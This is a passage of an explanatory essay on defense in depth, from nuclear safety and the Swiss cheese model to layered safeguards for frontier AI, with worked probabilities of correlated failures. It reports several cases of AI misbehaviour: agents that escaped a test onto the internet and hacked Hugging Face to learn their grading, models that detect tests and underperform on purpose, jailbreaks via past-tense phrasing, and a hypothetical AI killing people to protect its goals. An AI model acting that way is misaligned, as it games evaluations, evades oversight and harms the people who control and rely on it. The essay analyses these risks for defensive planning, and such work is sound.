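# Defense in depth against hard-to-assess AI risks, and the adaptation of cybersecurity frameworks to frontier AI

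## What is defense in depth?

Defense in depth means using several different safeguards, or layers, against a harm, so that the failure of one layer is not enough to let the harm through. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, illustrates the need for it with an accident. In January 1961, a US Air Force B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. One of the bombs began its detonation sequence. It had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the breakup of the aircraft defeated two more, and the last one held.

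Each bomb had an arming pin that blocked its internal power supply and came out only with a horizontal pull. The crew could pull it from the cockpit with a lanyard. According to a once-secret 1987 review, quoted in Wellerstein's *The final switch* (2013), the weapons bay twisted so violently that it pulled the pin from one bomb. The bomb then behaved as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. Its generator supplied power as it fell, its pressure-sensitive switches operated, its parachute opened, its timer ran, and on impact a crush switch sent the signal to fire. Only the ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit and had left on "safe", prevented a nuclear explosion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), that explosion would have been 260 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

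That switch gave little assurance of safety. Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, later described it as "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch". In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein transcribes, the laboratory's engineers mention about thirty other incidents in which a ready-safe switch operated by accident. On the second Goldsboro bomb, the impact turned the switch's indicator to "armed" but also broke the contacts that the bomb needed to detonate.

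Three years earlier, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor" for bombs of this type, partly because four separate control mechanisms had to operate before one could detonate. The papers are in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that accounts still differ on whether the bomb had four safety switches or six. In either case, the number of switches overstated the bomb's safety, because a single event could disable most of them together.

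### From trenches to reactors

The usual definition of defense in depth comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear power. Its glossary entry, *Defense in depth*, calls for multiple independent and redundant layers "so that no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". This rules out relying on one safeguard alone, however good the evidence for it, but does not specify the number of layers.

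In the NRC's *Defense in Depth*, the commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, traces the phrase to military use in the First World War, when the French and German armies stopped trusting a single front line and dug deep systems of connected trenches and strong points. During the Second World War, the engineers of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, spoke of "lines of defense", which included sealed fuel rods, shielding walls and backup cooling. They also had a "last ditch" device to shut down the reactor if the backup shutdown system failed. Using it would have wrecked the reactor to save the operators.

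In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, applied the same reasoning to power plants. Drouin (2016), in *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public*, quotes the commission's report on major reactor accidents, which concluded that even if a series of failures destroyed the core, the public would face no hazard unless two further lines of defense also failed. The term "defense in depth" seems to have entered nuclear work in 1958, again at Hanford, and the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a 1965 letter to Congress.

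Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016) found in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* that people have not always used or defined the term consistently since then. But the statements of purpose that NRC staff have collected agree that the layers compensate for uncertainty. Engineers may have little operating experience with a new design, or may misjudge the size of the shock it will have to survive.

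### The five levels

The most detailed scheme is in *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by a group of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It has five levels, each of which takes effect if the one before it fails.

Level 1 keeps the plant in normal operation through a careful choice of site and materials, wide design margins, trained staff, and controls that give operators enough time to respond. Level 2 detects and corrects departures from normal operation. Automatic systems adjust power, pressure or temperature before the reactor reaches its protection limits, and inspectors look for parts that are wearing out.

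Level 3 handles the accidents that designers have planned for, such as a burst coolant pipe. Dedicated safety systems protect the core and keep radioactive material inside the containment, the strong structure around the reactor. Level 4 handles more severe accidents. Operators try to slow the damage and protect the containment with any equipment the plant has, including equipment not installed for safety, and they can use any source of fresh water for cooling. Level 5 applies after a significant amount of radioactive material has escaped. Public authorities try to limit the harm to people by measuring exposure, telling residents to shelter or evacuate, and controlling the food supply.

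This scheme gives priority to prevention because a plant close to its normal state behaves predictably, and the further it drifts from that state, the less certain it is that a countermeasure will work. But the advisers did not let strength at one level excuse weakness at another. An operator may not keep a plant running with one element of the defense missing just because the others are in place. Accident management at Level 4 does not excuse poor design at earlier levels. Even a plant that is expected to contain a severe accident must have off-site emergency plans. Without such rules, the people responsible for each layer could easily become less careful because they are relying on the other layers.

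Engineers began with only three levels, which correspond roughly to the first three here. They added the last two, which cover severe accidents and off-site emergencies, largely because accidents had gone beyond what designers assumed. The most important of these was the 1979 core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### Redundancy, independence and diversity

Several layers help only if they do not all fail together. Drouin uses cooling-water pumps to explain the three design principles involved. Redundancy means having more than one pump for the same job, so the plant can survive an ordinary breakdown. Independence means the pumps have separate piping and compartments, so a fire or burst pipe in one room does not stop them all. Diversity means the pumps work in different ways. If an electric motor drives one and steam drives another, a power cut or a flaw in the motor design will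 not stop the steam pump.

Two layers are independent when the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Multiplying their separate chances of failure gives the chance that both fail only if they are independent. An event or flaw that disables several layers at once is a common-cause failure. In 1996, the IAEA's advisers gave fire, flood and earthquake as examples, and warned that such a hazard could start an accident and also disable the means of dealing with it.

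The National Research Council's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes what happened at the Japanese nuclear plant after an earthquake on March 11, 2011. The earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency diesel generators started within about a minute. Up to this point, the layers of defense worked as designed. The tsunami began to arrive about 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded pumps, generators, batteries and the panels that distribute power. Five of the six reactor units lost their main (alternating-current) supply within minutes, and three of those soon lost battery power too. The control rooms went dark and their instruments stopped working, so workers took batteries from vehicles to get readings. The fuel in all three reactors that had been running eventually melted.

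Level 4 also offered little protection, because the plant's manuals for severe accidents assumed that operators could read their instruments and had no procedure for losing every source of power. Level 5 was weakened too. According to NucNet's *IAEA Fukushima Report* (2015), earthquake damage to roads and communications made evacuation harder, and the authorities had no coordinated plan for a nuclear emergency and a natural disaster at the same time.

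One emergency generator survived, at Unit 6. It was air-cooled and stood above the flood. By the next morning, workers had completed a cable link that let it power Unit 5 as well.

The IAEA concluded that the concept remained valid but that plants had applied it badly, with too little independence, redundancy, diversity and protection against hazards. Its advisers repeated this in the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), and warned that small modular reactors could be more prone to common-cause failure because several may share a site and even a control room. The IAEA had codified the principle itself, so one might discount its verdict. The generator at Unit 6 is better evidence, since it differed from the others in just the ways the principle recommends.

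### The Swiss cheese model

Outside nuclear engineering, many people know defense in depth through a picture that the psychologist James Reason drew to explain accidents in complex organizations. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) brought the picture to a medical audience. It shows each layer of defense as a slice of Swiss cheese with holes in it. The layers can include alarms, physical barriers, surgeons, pilots and written procedures. Unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard through.

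Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, such as slips, mistakes and broken rules. Their effects are immediate and usually short-lived. At Chernobyl in 1986, the operators switched off one safety system after another just before the explosion. Latent conditions, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, managers and writers of procedures, and they can lie dormant for years. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues summarize an earlier account by Reason, in which safety barriers break down at four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for those acts, supervision, and the influence of the organization as a whole.

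The distinction is useful because an organization can look for latent conditions and remove them before an accident, even though nobody can predict which slip an operator will make tomorrow. The lanyards on the Goldsboro bombs were one such condition. They made the pins easier for the crew to pull and posed no obvious danger while the aircraft held together, and the military had already begun a program to remove them. At Fukushima, the designers had estimated the height of a possible tsunami mainly from historical records, and nobody had redone the estimate with better geological data, so backup power stood within reach of the water for decades.

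People who know the Swiss cheese model can still have trouble applying it. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, surveyed 85 people, mostly from health care, who said they knew the model well. When asked how to make a system safer, 89 percent chose plugging a hole, but only 32 percent chose adding a slice, which is the central recommendation of defense in depth. Only 31 percent recognized that an active error is one of the holes. The respondents were volunteers, so the figures may not hold for the whole profession. Perneger attributed some of the confusion to Reason, who redrew the model several times between 1990 and 2000 and eventually left out the chains of causes behind the holes.

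Reason also described resilient systems, which withstand the dangers of their work and still achieve their aims. His examples were aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and nuclear power plants with few accidents, whose staff expect errors, rehearse familiar failures and try to imagine new ones. More broadly, resilience is the ability of an institution or society to withstand harm, limit it and recover, and layered defenses are one way to achieve it. SEBoK's *Defense in depth (glossary)* classifies defense in depth as a principle of resilience and calls for at least two ways to address any single vulnerability.

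### The idea in cybersecurity

In Reason's picture the holes line up by chance, whereas people who attack computer networks search for the holes and try to line them up. The phrase "defense in depth" nonetheless became common in cybersecurity in the 2000s, with several meanings.

Some practitioners use "layers" to mean people, process and technology, such as staff who can recognize a fraudulent email, rules about who approves access to sensitive files, and software that detects malicious code. Others mean successive zones of a network. An intruder who gets past the outer firewall, a filter on incoming traffic, reaches only the public-facing servers and must break through another boundary to reach the internal databases. A system can have layers in one sense but not the other. If one administrator's password opens all five zones of a network, the zones offer little protection against a thief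 who has that password.

On a more administrative reading, the layers are families of controls. A control is a specific technical or organizational protective measure, such as giving each user only the access a task needs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes widely used voluntary frameworks for managing risk, maintains a catalog of cybersecurity controls. Ee and colleagues count about 1,000 controls in the catalog, in 20 families. Each family groups related controls, so an organization can use the catalog to see which kinds of protection it lacks.

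Defense in depth organizes the whole field of reactor safety but is less central to cybersecurity, where Ee and colleagues point out that it coexists with several other concepts. They still chose cybersecurity as their main model for AI. They write about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their own definition comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which in 2023 limited the term to large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Under either definition, a model that qualifies as frontier AI at release will later stop qualifying.

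## Why use layers when a risk cannot be forecast?

Reactor engineers used layers to make up for what they did not know about a new design. People who assess frontier AI know even less about the models they test. A reactor does one job at one site, whereas millions of people can use the same AI model to write software, get medical advice or plan a crime, and no tester can try every use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review by more than 100 experts, adds that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside the model, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output.

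Testing is of limited help because models can behave differently in real use than they do in tests. Bengio and colleagues call this difference the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Other researchers got past safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. Some models can also tell a test from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their real ability.

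Some AI risks are hard to assess, meaning that nobody can estimate their likelihood, size or form well enough to choose one precise countermeasure. Insurers can price car accidents because they have data on many of them, but nobody has data on AI catastrophes. Inconsistent definitions add to the difficulty, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found for "loss of control" over AI in *The Loss of Control Playbook*.

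### The evidence dilemma

Governments still have to decide what to do about risks they cannot forecast, and when. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and major laws usually take years to pass. Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed.

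Rules based on computing power show the danger of acting early. Some governments apply stricter requirements to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer when answering a question, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than those governments expected.

Biological weapons show the danger of waiting for proof of a risk before adding safeguards. In 2025, several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Proof either way might have taken years, so the developers released the models with additional safeguards. They could do this without knowing how large the risk was.

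The dilemma alone is not a reason to choose layers, because a government could also respond to it by paying for better evidence or by delaying new models.

### From uncertainty to several safeguards

A countermeasure designed for one specific harm is useful only if planners forecast that harm correctly. A filter that blocks instructions for making one toxin is nearly useless if attackers want another. Other measures help against many kinds of harm. A hospital with offline copies of its records can recover from a ransomware attack, a faulty software update, or an AI agent that deletes the wrong files. If planners cannot tell which harm is coming, they may do better to fund several broad measures than to base their entire defense on one estimate.

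Whether layers do better than a single targeted defense depends on the numbers. Suppose a government has $30 million and fears three scenarios: an AI-assisted attack on hospital networks, an engineered pathogen, and an AI agent that escapes its developer's control. Exactly one of these will happen, and without protection it would cause 100 units of harm. The government could spend all the money on protecting hospital networks, which would prevent 90 percent of the harm from that attack and none from the other two. Or it could divide the money among early warning, emergency services and backup systems, which together would prevent half the harm in every scenario.

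| What happens | Harm if the budget is concentrated | Harm if the budget is spread |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on hospital networks | 10 | 50 |
| Engineered pathogen | 100 | 50 |
| Escaped AI agent | 100 | 50 |

If the scenarios are equally likely, the concentrated budget leaves an average of 55 units of harm and the spread budget leaves 50. If the hospital attack has probability *p*, the concentrated budget leaves an average of 100 − 90*p* units, which is below 50 only when *p* is above five-ninths, or about 56 percent. An adviser with good reason to put *p* at 80 percent should therefore concentrate the money. But if competent advisers' estimates range from 20 to 80 percent, the expected harm from concentrating could range from 82 units down to 28, while the spread budget leaves 50 at any probability.

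The result also depends on how well the broad measures work. If they prevented only a quarter of the harm, they would leave 75 units, and concentrating the money would be better on average even with equal odds. A government that cared most about avoiding the worst case would still spread its money, because the worst case would then be 75 units of harm instead of 100. So uncertainty about the threat favors layers only if the layers are reasonably effective and no single flaw disables them all.

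### Prevention, response and resilience

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) applies this reasoning to human extinction. Most disasters come nowhere near killing everyone, which the paper attributes to three layers of defense. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually rebuild.

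For any one risk, let *c* be the probability that it gets past prevention in a given period, *g* the probability that it then gets past response, and *e* the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction from that risk is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*. This holds even if the layers are not independent, because *g* and *e* are conditional on the earlier layers having failed.

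With invented values of 10 percent for *c*, 50 percent for *g* and 2 percent for *e*, the probability of extinction, *p*, is 0.1 percent. Cutting *c* by one percentage point lowers *p* by a tenth, but cutting *e* by the same amount halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which of the three probabilities the available money can halve the most times. This helps with hard-to-assess risks because halving *e* halves *p*, whether *p* is one in a thousand or one in a million. Planners still need some idea of what a program would achieve.

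The first money spent on any layer usually buys the cheapest improvements. As these run out, the next dollar does more good in another layer, so a large budget should normally be split among all three. A small budget may be best spent on one layer, and some layers may not be worth funding at all. For example, a large asteroid impact would almost certainly have global effects, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies, but little on keeping the damage from spreading.

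One example is an AI system that learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. People would not have foreseen the danger, so they could hardly have designed a specific safeguard against it. The harm could grow in one large step, leaving few chances to respond. A system trying to kill everyone could also anticipate the survivors' plans. The formula gives the highest probability to risks like this, which are likely to get past all three layers.

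The formula covers only extinction. Someone who also cares about smaller disasters would probably put a larger share into prevention, since few disasters reach the last layer. The formula also leaves out how one layer affects another. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread of a disease but also delay research on a treatment.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience

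The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want several defenses, but they reject basing policy on probabilities of catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and argue that people can remain in control of it. They argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or an exact model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so published estimates are personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of policies are uncertain too, and a restriction meant to reduce risk could increase it.

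They conclude that governments should prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Most of their resilience recommendations are meant to meet this standard, including protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, and building early warning systems. They also recommend some policies that do not meet it, such as encouraging companies to release models openly. Open release would spread the means of defense, but they concede that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

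In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answer the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify limits on what companies may release. They point to the worms that spread across the early internet. Software makers responded by testing their products automatically, paying people who reported flaws and getting better at distributing fixes, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Biological defenses can work similarly. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop an attacker whether or not the attacker used AI.

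The internet comparison has limits, some of which its proponents acknowledge. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Defenders also learned a great deal from successful attacks, which is an acceptable way to learn about most computer worms but not about pandemics.

Kapoor and Narayanan set out their most detailed scheme of layers in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), after AI agents had begun to cause such incidents. In one case, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The paper responds with four lines of defense. Alignment changes the AI system so that it is less likely to act harmfully. AI control restricts what the system can do even if alignment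 fails. The Hungarian news site Origo, in its account of the scheme, gives the examples of running an agent without access to the open internet and monitoring it in real time. Downstream defenses protect likely targets, for instance with AI tools that detect intruders. Resilience means having plans and backups to restore vital systems after an attack succeeds.

Alignment and control offer little protection against people who deliberately use AI to do harm, so Kapoor and Narayanan also want the other two layers. They think AI companies support defense in depth in principle but have put most of their effort into alignment, and that control now needs investment most urgently. They believe known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

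*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, disputes the idea that control can be enough without alignment. If that criticism is right, the four lines of defense cannot substitute for one another, because a capable system with harmful aims might get around the three other than alignment.

### The case for numbers

Even when a risk cannot be forecast, anyone choosing layers still has to decide what to protect. That requires a threat model, an account of who or what could cause harm and how. At Fukushima, the backup power failed because the threat model set the maximum tsunami height too low.

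Defenders of layered defenses can reply that a rough threat model is enough. A hospital that pays for backups needs to know that it could lose its records, but it doesn't need to know who might attack or how likely an attack is. This reply is reasonable, but even a rough threat model can still leave out something important. Kapoor and Narayanan now say that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

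Broad goals also make it easy to spend money without a clear purpose. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". Yet ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026) collected views from more than 50 experts, who could not agree on a definition of resilience. Some meant restoring damaged systems and others meant satisfying regulators.

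Defense in depth also provides no rule for when to stop adding layers. Each one costs money, and many slow down useful work. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would keep funding a layer until the next dollar did more good elsewhere, but a planner has to estimate what each layer achieves to apply that rule.

Supporters of quantified risk assessment can make a strong case on this. Anyone who declares a model safe enough to release has estimated its risk, even if they never wrote the estimate down. A written estimate, with a range and a list of assumptions, lets others find the weakest assumption and check it against later events. An estimate can also be useful without being precise. In the example of the two budgets, the government only had to know whether *p* was above or below 56 percent. A government that refused to estimate *p* could have spread its money across threats even when one was clearly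 the most likely.

Other industries already work roughly this way. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), makers of aircraft, medical devices and defense software must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product's risk stays below a limit set by the regulator. The developer has the burden of proof, so if poor evidence leaves the risk uncertain, the product does not go on sale.

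Evidence for forecasting AI risks is hard to get. Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behavior. Estimates of the overall danger are even weaker. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. That figure may be a good reason for alarm, but a government cannot use it to decide which safeguard to buy. Numbers are more useful for narrower questions that people can test, such as how often a filter misses a known type of attack.

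### The case for a halt

Some critics think that layers make it too easy to carry on with something dangerous. The model releases of 2025 can be read that way, since the developers could not rule out a catastrophic use but added safeguards and went ahead. Nuclear operators have less freedom, because the IAEA's advisers do not let them run a plant with one element of its defense missing. Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that there was no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before it released a model.

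This criticizes how companies apply the principle more than the principle itself. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that prevention, the first layer, can include replacing an accident-prone technology with a safer one. A company that cites defense in depth but ignores that option has left out part of prevention.

Harms that leave no time for the later layers are a more serious problem. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates cases where regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. An emergency plan comes too late in the impossible cases, and he calls for immediate investment to limit what such a system could attack. Advocates of layered defense can accept this and move money to measures that take effect early.

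Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful that there will be warnings. They note that the misbehaving agents of 2026 attracted wide attention while still far from causing serious harm, and that the agents were bad at hiding what they had done. This is evidence, but it comes only from agents that somebody caught, and more capable agents may hide their actions better.

Very slow harms are also hard to stop with layers, because there is no single failure that a second safeguard could catch. Bengio and colleagues expect defense in depth to help less with the effects of AI on jobs or on people's ability to think for themselves, because these come from widespread ordinary use.

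Those who want to halt AI development argue from the fact that some losses are permanent. *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* (Common Dreams, 2026) favors slower and more tightly regulated development, and states that "catastrophic or existential harms cannot be paid for after the fact". Soares (2026) calls for immediate action in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. He also co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states his view of superhuman AI.

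The strongest case for a halt rests on the same uncertainty that supports layers. People can test safeguards only against existing systems, and a much more capable system might defeat several safeguards at once, leaving no chance to improve them. Like layers, a halt can be justified without an exact probability, because avoiding extinction is worth a few years of delayed benefits whether the chance of it is 1 percent or 50 percent. And if developers make models more capable faster than everyone else can build defenses, the layers grow weaker relative to the threat each year.

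Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could enforce a halt. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and they estimate that publicly available models are at most months behind the best. They also warn that a society that relied on restrictions would be badly exposed if someone found a cheaper way to train models. These are strong arguments against using a halt as the only safeguard, but weaker ones against combining it with other measures. They accept that early testing of new models could give defenders more time to prepare, and a halt of only months could do the same if defenders used the time to fix vulnerable systems.

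## How much protection do several layers add?

A company that releases a powerful model behind several safeguards needs some idea of how much protection each one adds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The calculation is short, but the answer depends heavily on whether the layers tend to fail together.

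### The product rule

Suppose a company uses three programs to stop people from getting its model's help with cyberattacks. One checks users' requests, one checks the model's answers, and one reviews whole conversations for suspicious patterns. Each program misses 10 percent of harmful attempts, and an attempt succeeds only if all three miss it.

If the programs fail independently, of 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the first program, 10 of those get past the second, and one gets past the third. The chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent. By the product rule, the chance that several independent layers all fail is their separate chances of failure multiplied together.

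Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion, far better than a single technique that fails only 1 percent of the time. But if the ten always fail together, the chance of disaster is still 10 percent, so nine of them add no protection.

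It is valid to multiply the probabilities in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' extinction formula because each is conditional on the earlier layers failing. But it is a mistake to test each layer separately and then multiply the results.

### Failures with a shared cause

The company's three programs might run on the same server. If the server overloads and skips its checks, all three fail at once, as most of the backup power at Fukushima did when the tsunami arrived. Engineers often allow for such events with the beta-factor model. The beta factor, *β*, is the share of a layer's failures that come from a cause that disables every layer. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *q*, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

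*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)ⁿ

The first term covers the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide. If *β* is one-tenth, the server overloads on 1 percent of attempts, and each program fails independently on about another 9 percent. The chance that all three fail is then 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1 percent. That is about 11 times the product rule's figure, even though nine-tenths of each program's failures are unrelated to the server. Adding seven more programs on the same server would lower the chance that all of them fail only to 1.0 percent.

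*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites engineers who had some hardware data with *β* between 0.07 and 0.4. In that range, the company's programs would have a 0.8 to 4 percent chance of failing together. Another example from the same engineers is a system that works as long as two of its three components work and may fail at most once in 1,000 times. If the components failed independently, each could fail 1.8 percent of the time, but with a realistic allowance for shared causes, each would have to fail less than 0.5 percent of the time.

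Littlewood also questions whether *β* stays the same as the layers improve. Suppose the company halves each program's failure rate to 5 percent by fixing ordinary bugs, but does nothing about the server. The server still overloads on 1 percent of attempts, so joint failures stay at about 1 percent, rather than falling to the roughly 0.5 percent they would be if *β* were still one-tenth. Littlewood found little hard evidence on how often this happens.

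### Attacks that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together when nothing has broken down, because some attacks are hard for all of them to stop. Suppose 90 percent of attempts are crude and get past each program only 2 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent are skilled and get past each program 82 percent of the time. Each program still misses 10 percent of attempts on average, since 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.1. But the chance that all three miss an attempt is now

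0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ ≈ 0.055

or about 5.5 percent, which is 55 times the product rule's figure. Nearly all of the successful attempts are skilled ones. If the first program misses an attempt, there is an 82 percent chance that the attempt was a skilled one, so the chance that the second program also misses it rises from 10 percent to about 68 percent.

| How the layers fail | All three fail | All ten fail |
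|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
| A tenth of failures share a cause | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Some attacks are hard for every layer | 5.5% | 1.4% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

Each layer fails 10 percent of the time in every row, so a company that tested its layers one by one could not tell which row described its system. Extra layers help more against hard attacks than against a shared cause, because each gives another chance to catch a skilled attempt. The 1.4 percent is probably optimistic, because the calculation gives the tenth program the same chance as the first of stopping an attack that has already beaten nine.

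### Repeated attempts

These figures are for a single attempt, and an attacker can usually try again. If each try has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that 1,000 tries all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. At 1.1 percent per try, that chance is about 67 percent after only 100 tries.

The company can do much better if it also looks for people who keep trying. Suppose that after each failed try there is a 5 percent chance that it catches and bans the attacker. Each try then has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding and a chance of almost 5 percent of ending in a ban. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is

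0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent. A fourth independent program that also missed 10 percent of attempts would help less, because without bans the attacker would still have about a 10 percent chance of success over 1,000 tries.

The 2 percent figure holds only if a ban is final. An attacker who can open 50 accounts brings the chance of success back up to about 63 percent. Bans also do little against someone who already has a good method. In the earlier example, skilled attempts get past all three programs 55 percent of the time, so an attacker who makes only skilled attempts has a 96 percent chance of succeeding before a ban.

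### Separately written programs

Software engineers had to face the question of independence with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. Its supporters assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using a pair of separately written programs to control the A310's wing flaps, and Swedish State Railways was using such pairs to control signals.

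*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large test of that assumption. A total of 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million test cases.

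Six of the programs never failed, and the rest were right in more than 99 percent of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases. They actually did so in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. The specification caused neither fault, and students at both universities made the same mistakes. The program by the student with the most relevant work experience also shared several faults with others.

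Even so, the extra programs helped considerably. The average single program failed on about 700 of the million cases. The published counts imply that if a system used three of the 27 programs, chosen at random, at least two of them would fail together on about 37 cases, making the system about 19 times as reliable as one program. If failures were independent, as the product rule assumes, the figure would have been about one case, an improvement of more than 600 times.

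Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other problems. The longest program had only 1,004 lines, and most of the students had worked as programmers for less than a year. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it. The question has become practical again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

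### Why independent work leads to shared failures

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee proposed that this happens because some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. Littlewood gives the example of software that flies an aircraft. Any team will find it harder to program a landing in severe, shifting winds than level flight in calm weather. If one program fails on an input, that input was probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too.

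For a given input, let *θ* be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. The probability that two such programs both fail on a random input is

(average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the product rule. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, so the product rule is correct only if every input is equally hard, and otherwise its result is too low. In the example of crude and skilled attacks, the variance is 0.0576, so 6.8 percent of attempts get past both programs, compared with the 1 percent the product rule gives.

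Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to programs deliberately developed by different methods, so that different inputs are hard for each. The covariance then replaces the variance, and it measures whether inputs that are hard for one program also tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

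For example, suppose half of all attacks arrive as text and half as images. One filter misses 2 percent of the text attacks and 18 percent of the image attacks, and a second filter does the reverse. Each misses 10 percent overall, so the product rule predicts that both will miss 1 percent of attacks. But the chance that both miss an attack of either type is 0.02 × 0.18, or 0.36 percent. Littlewood and Miller showed that such a result is possible in theory. Finding out whether two real safeguards achieve it requires testing both against the same attacks.

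### Overlap among security products

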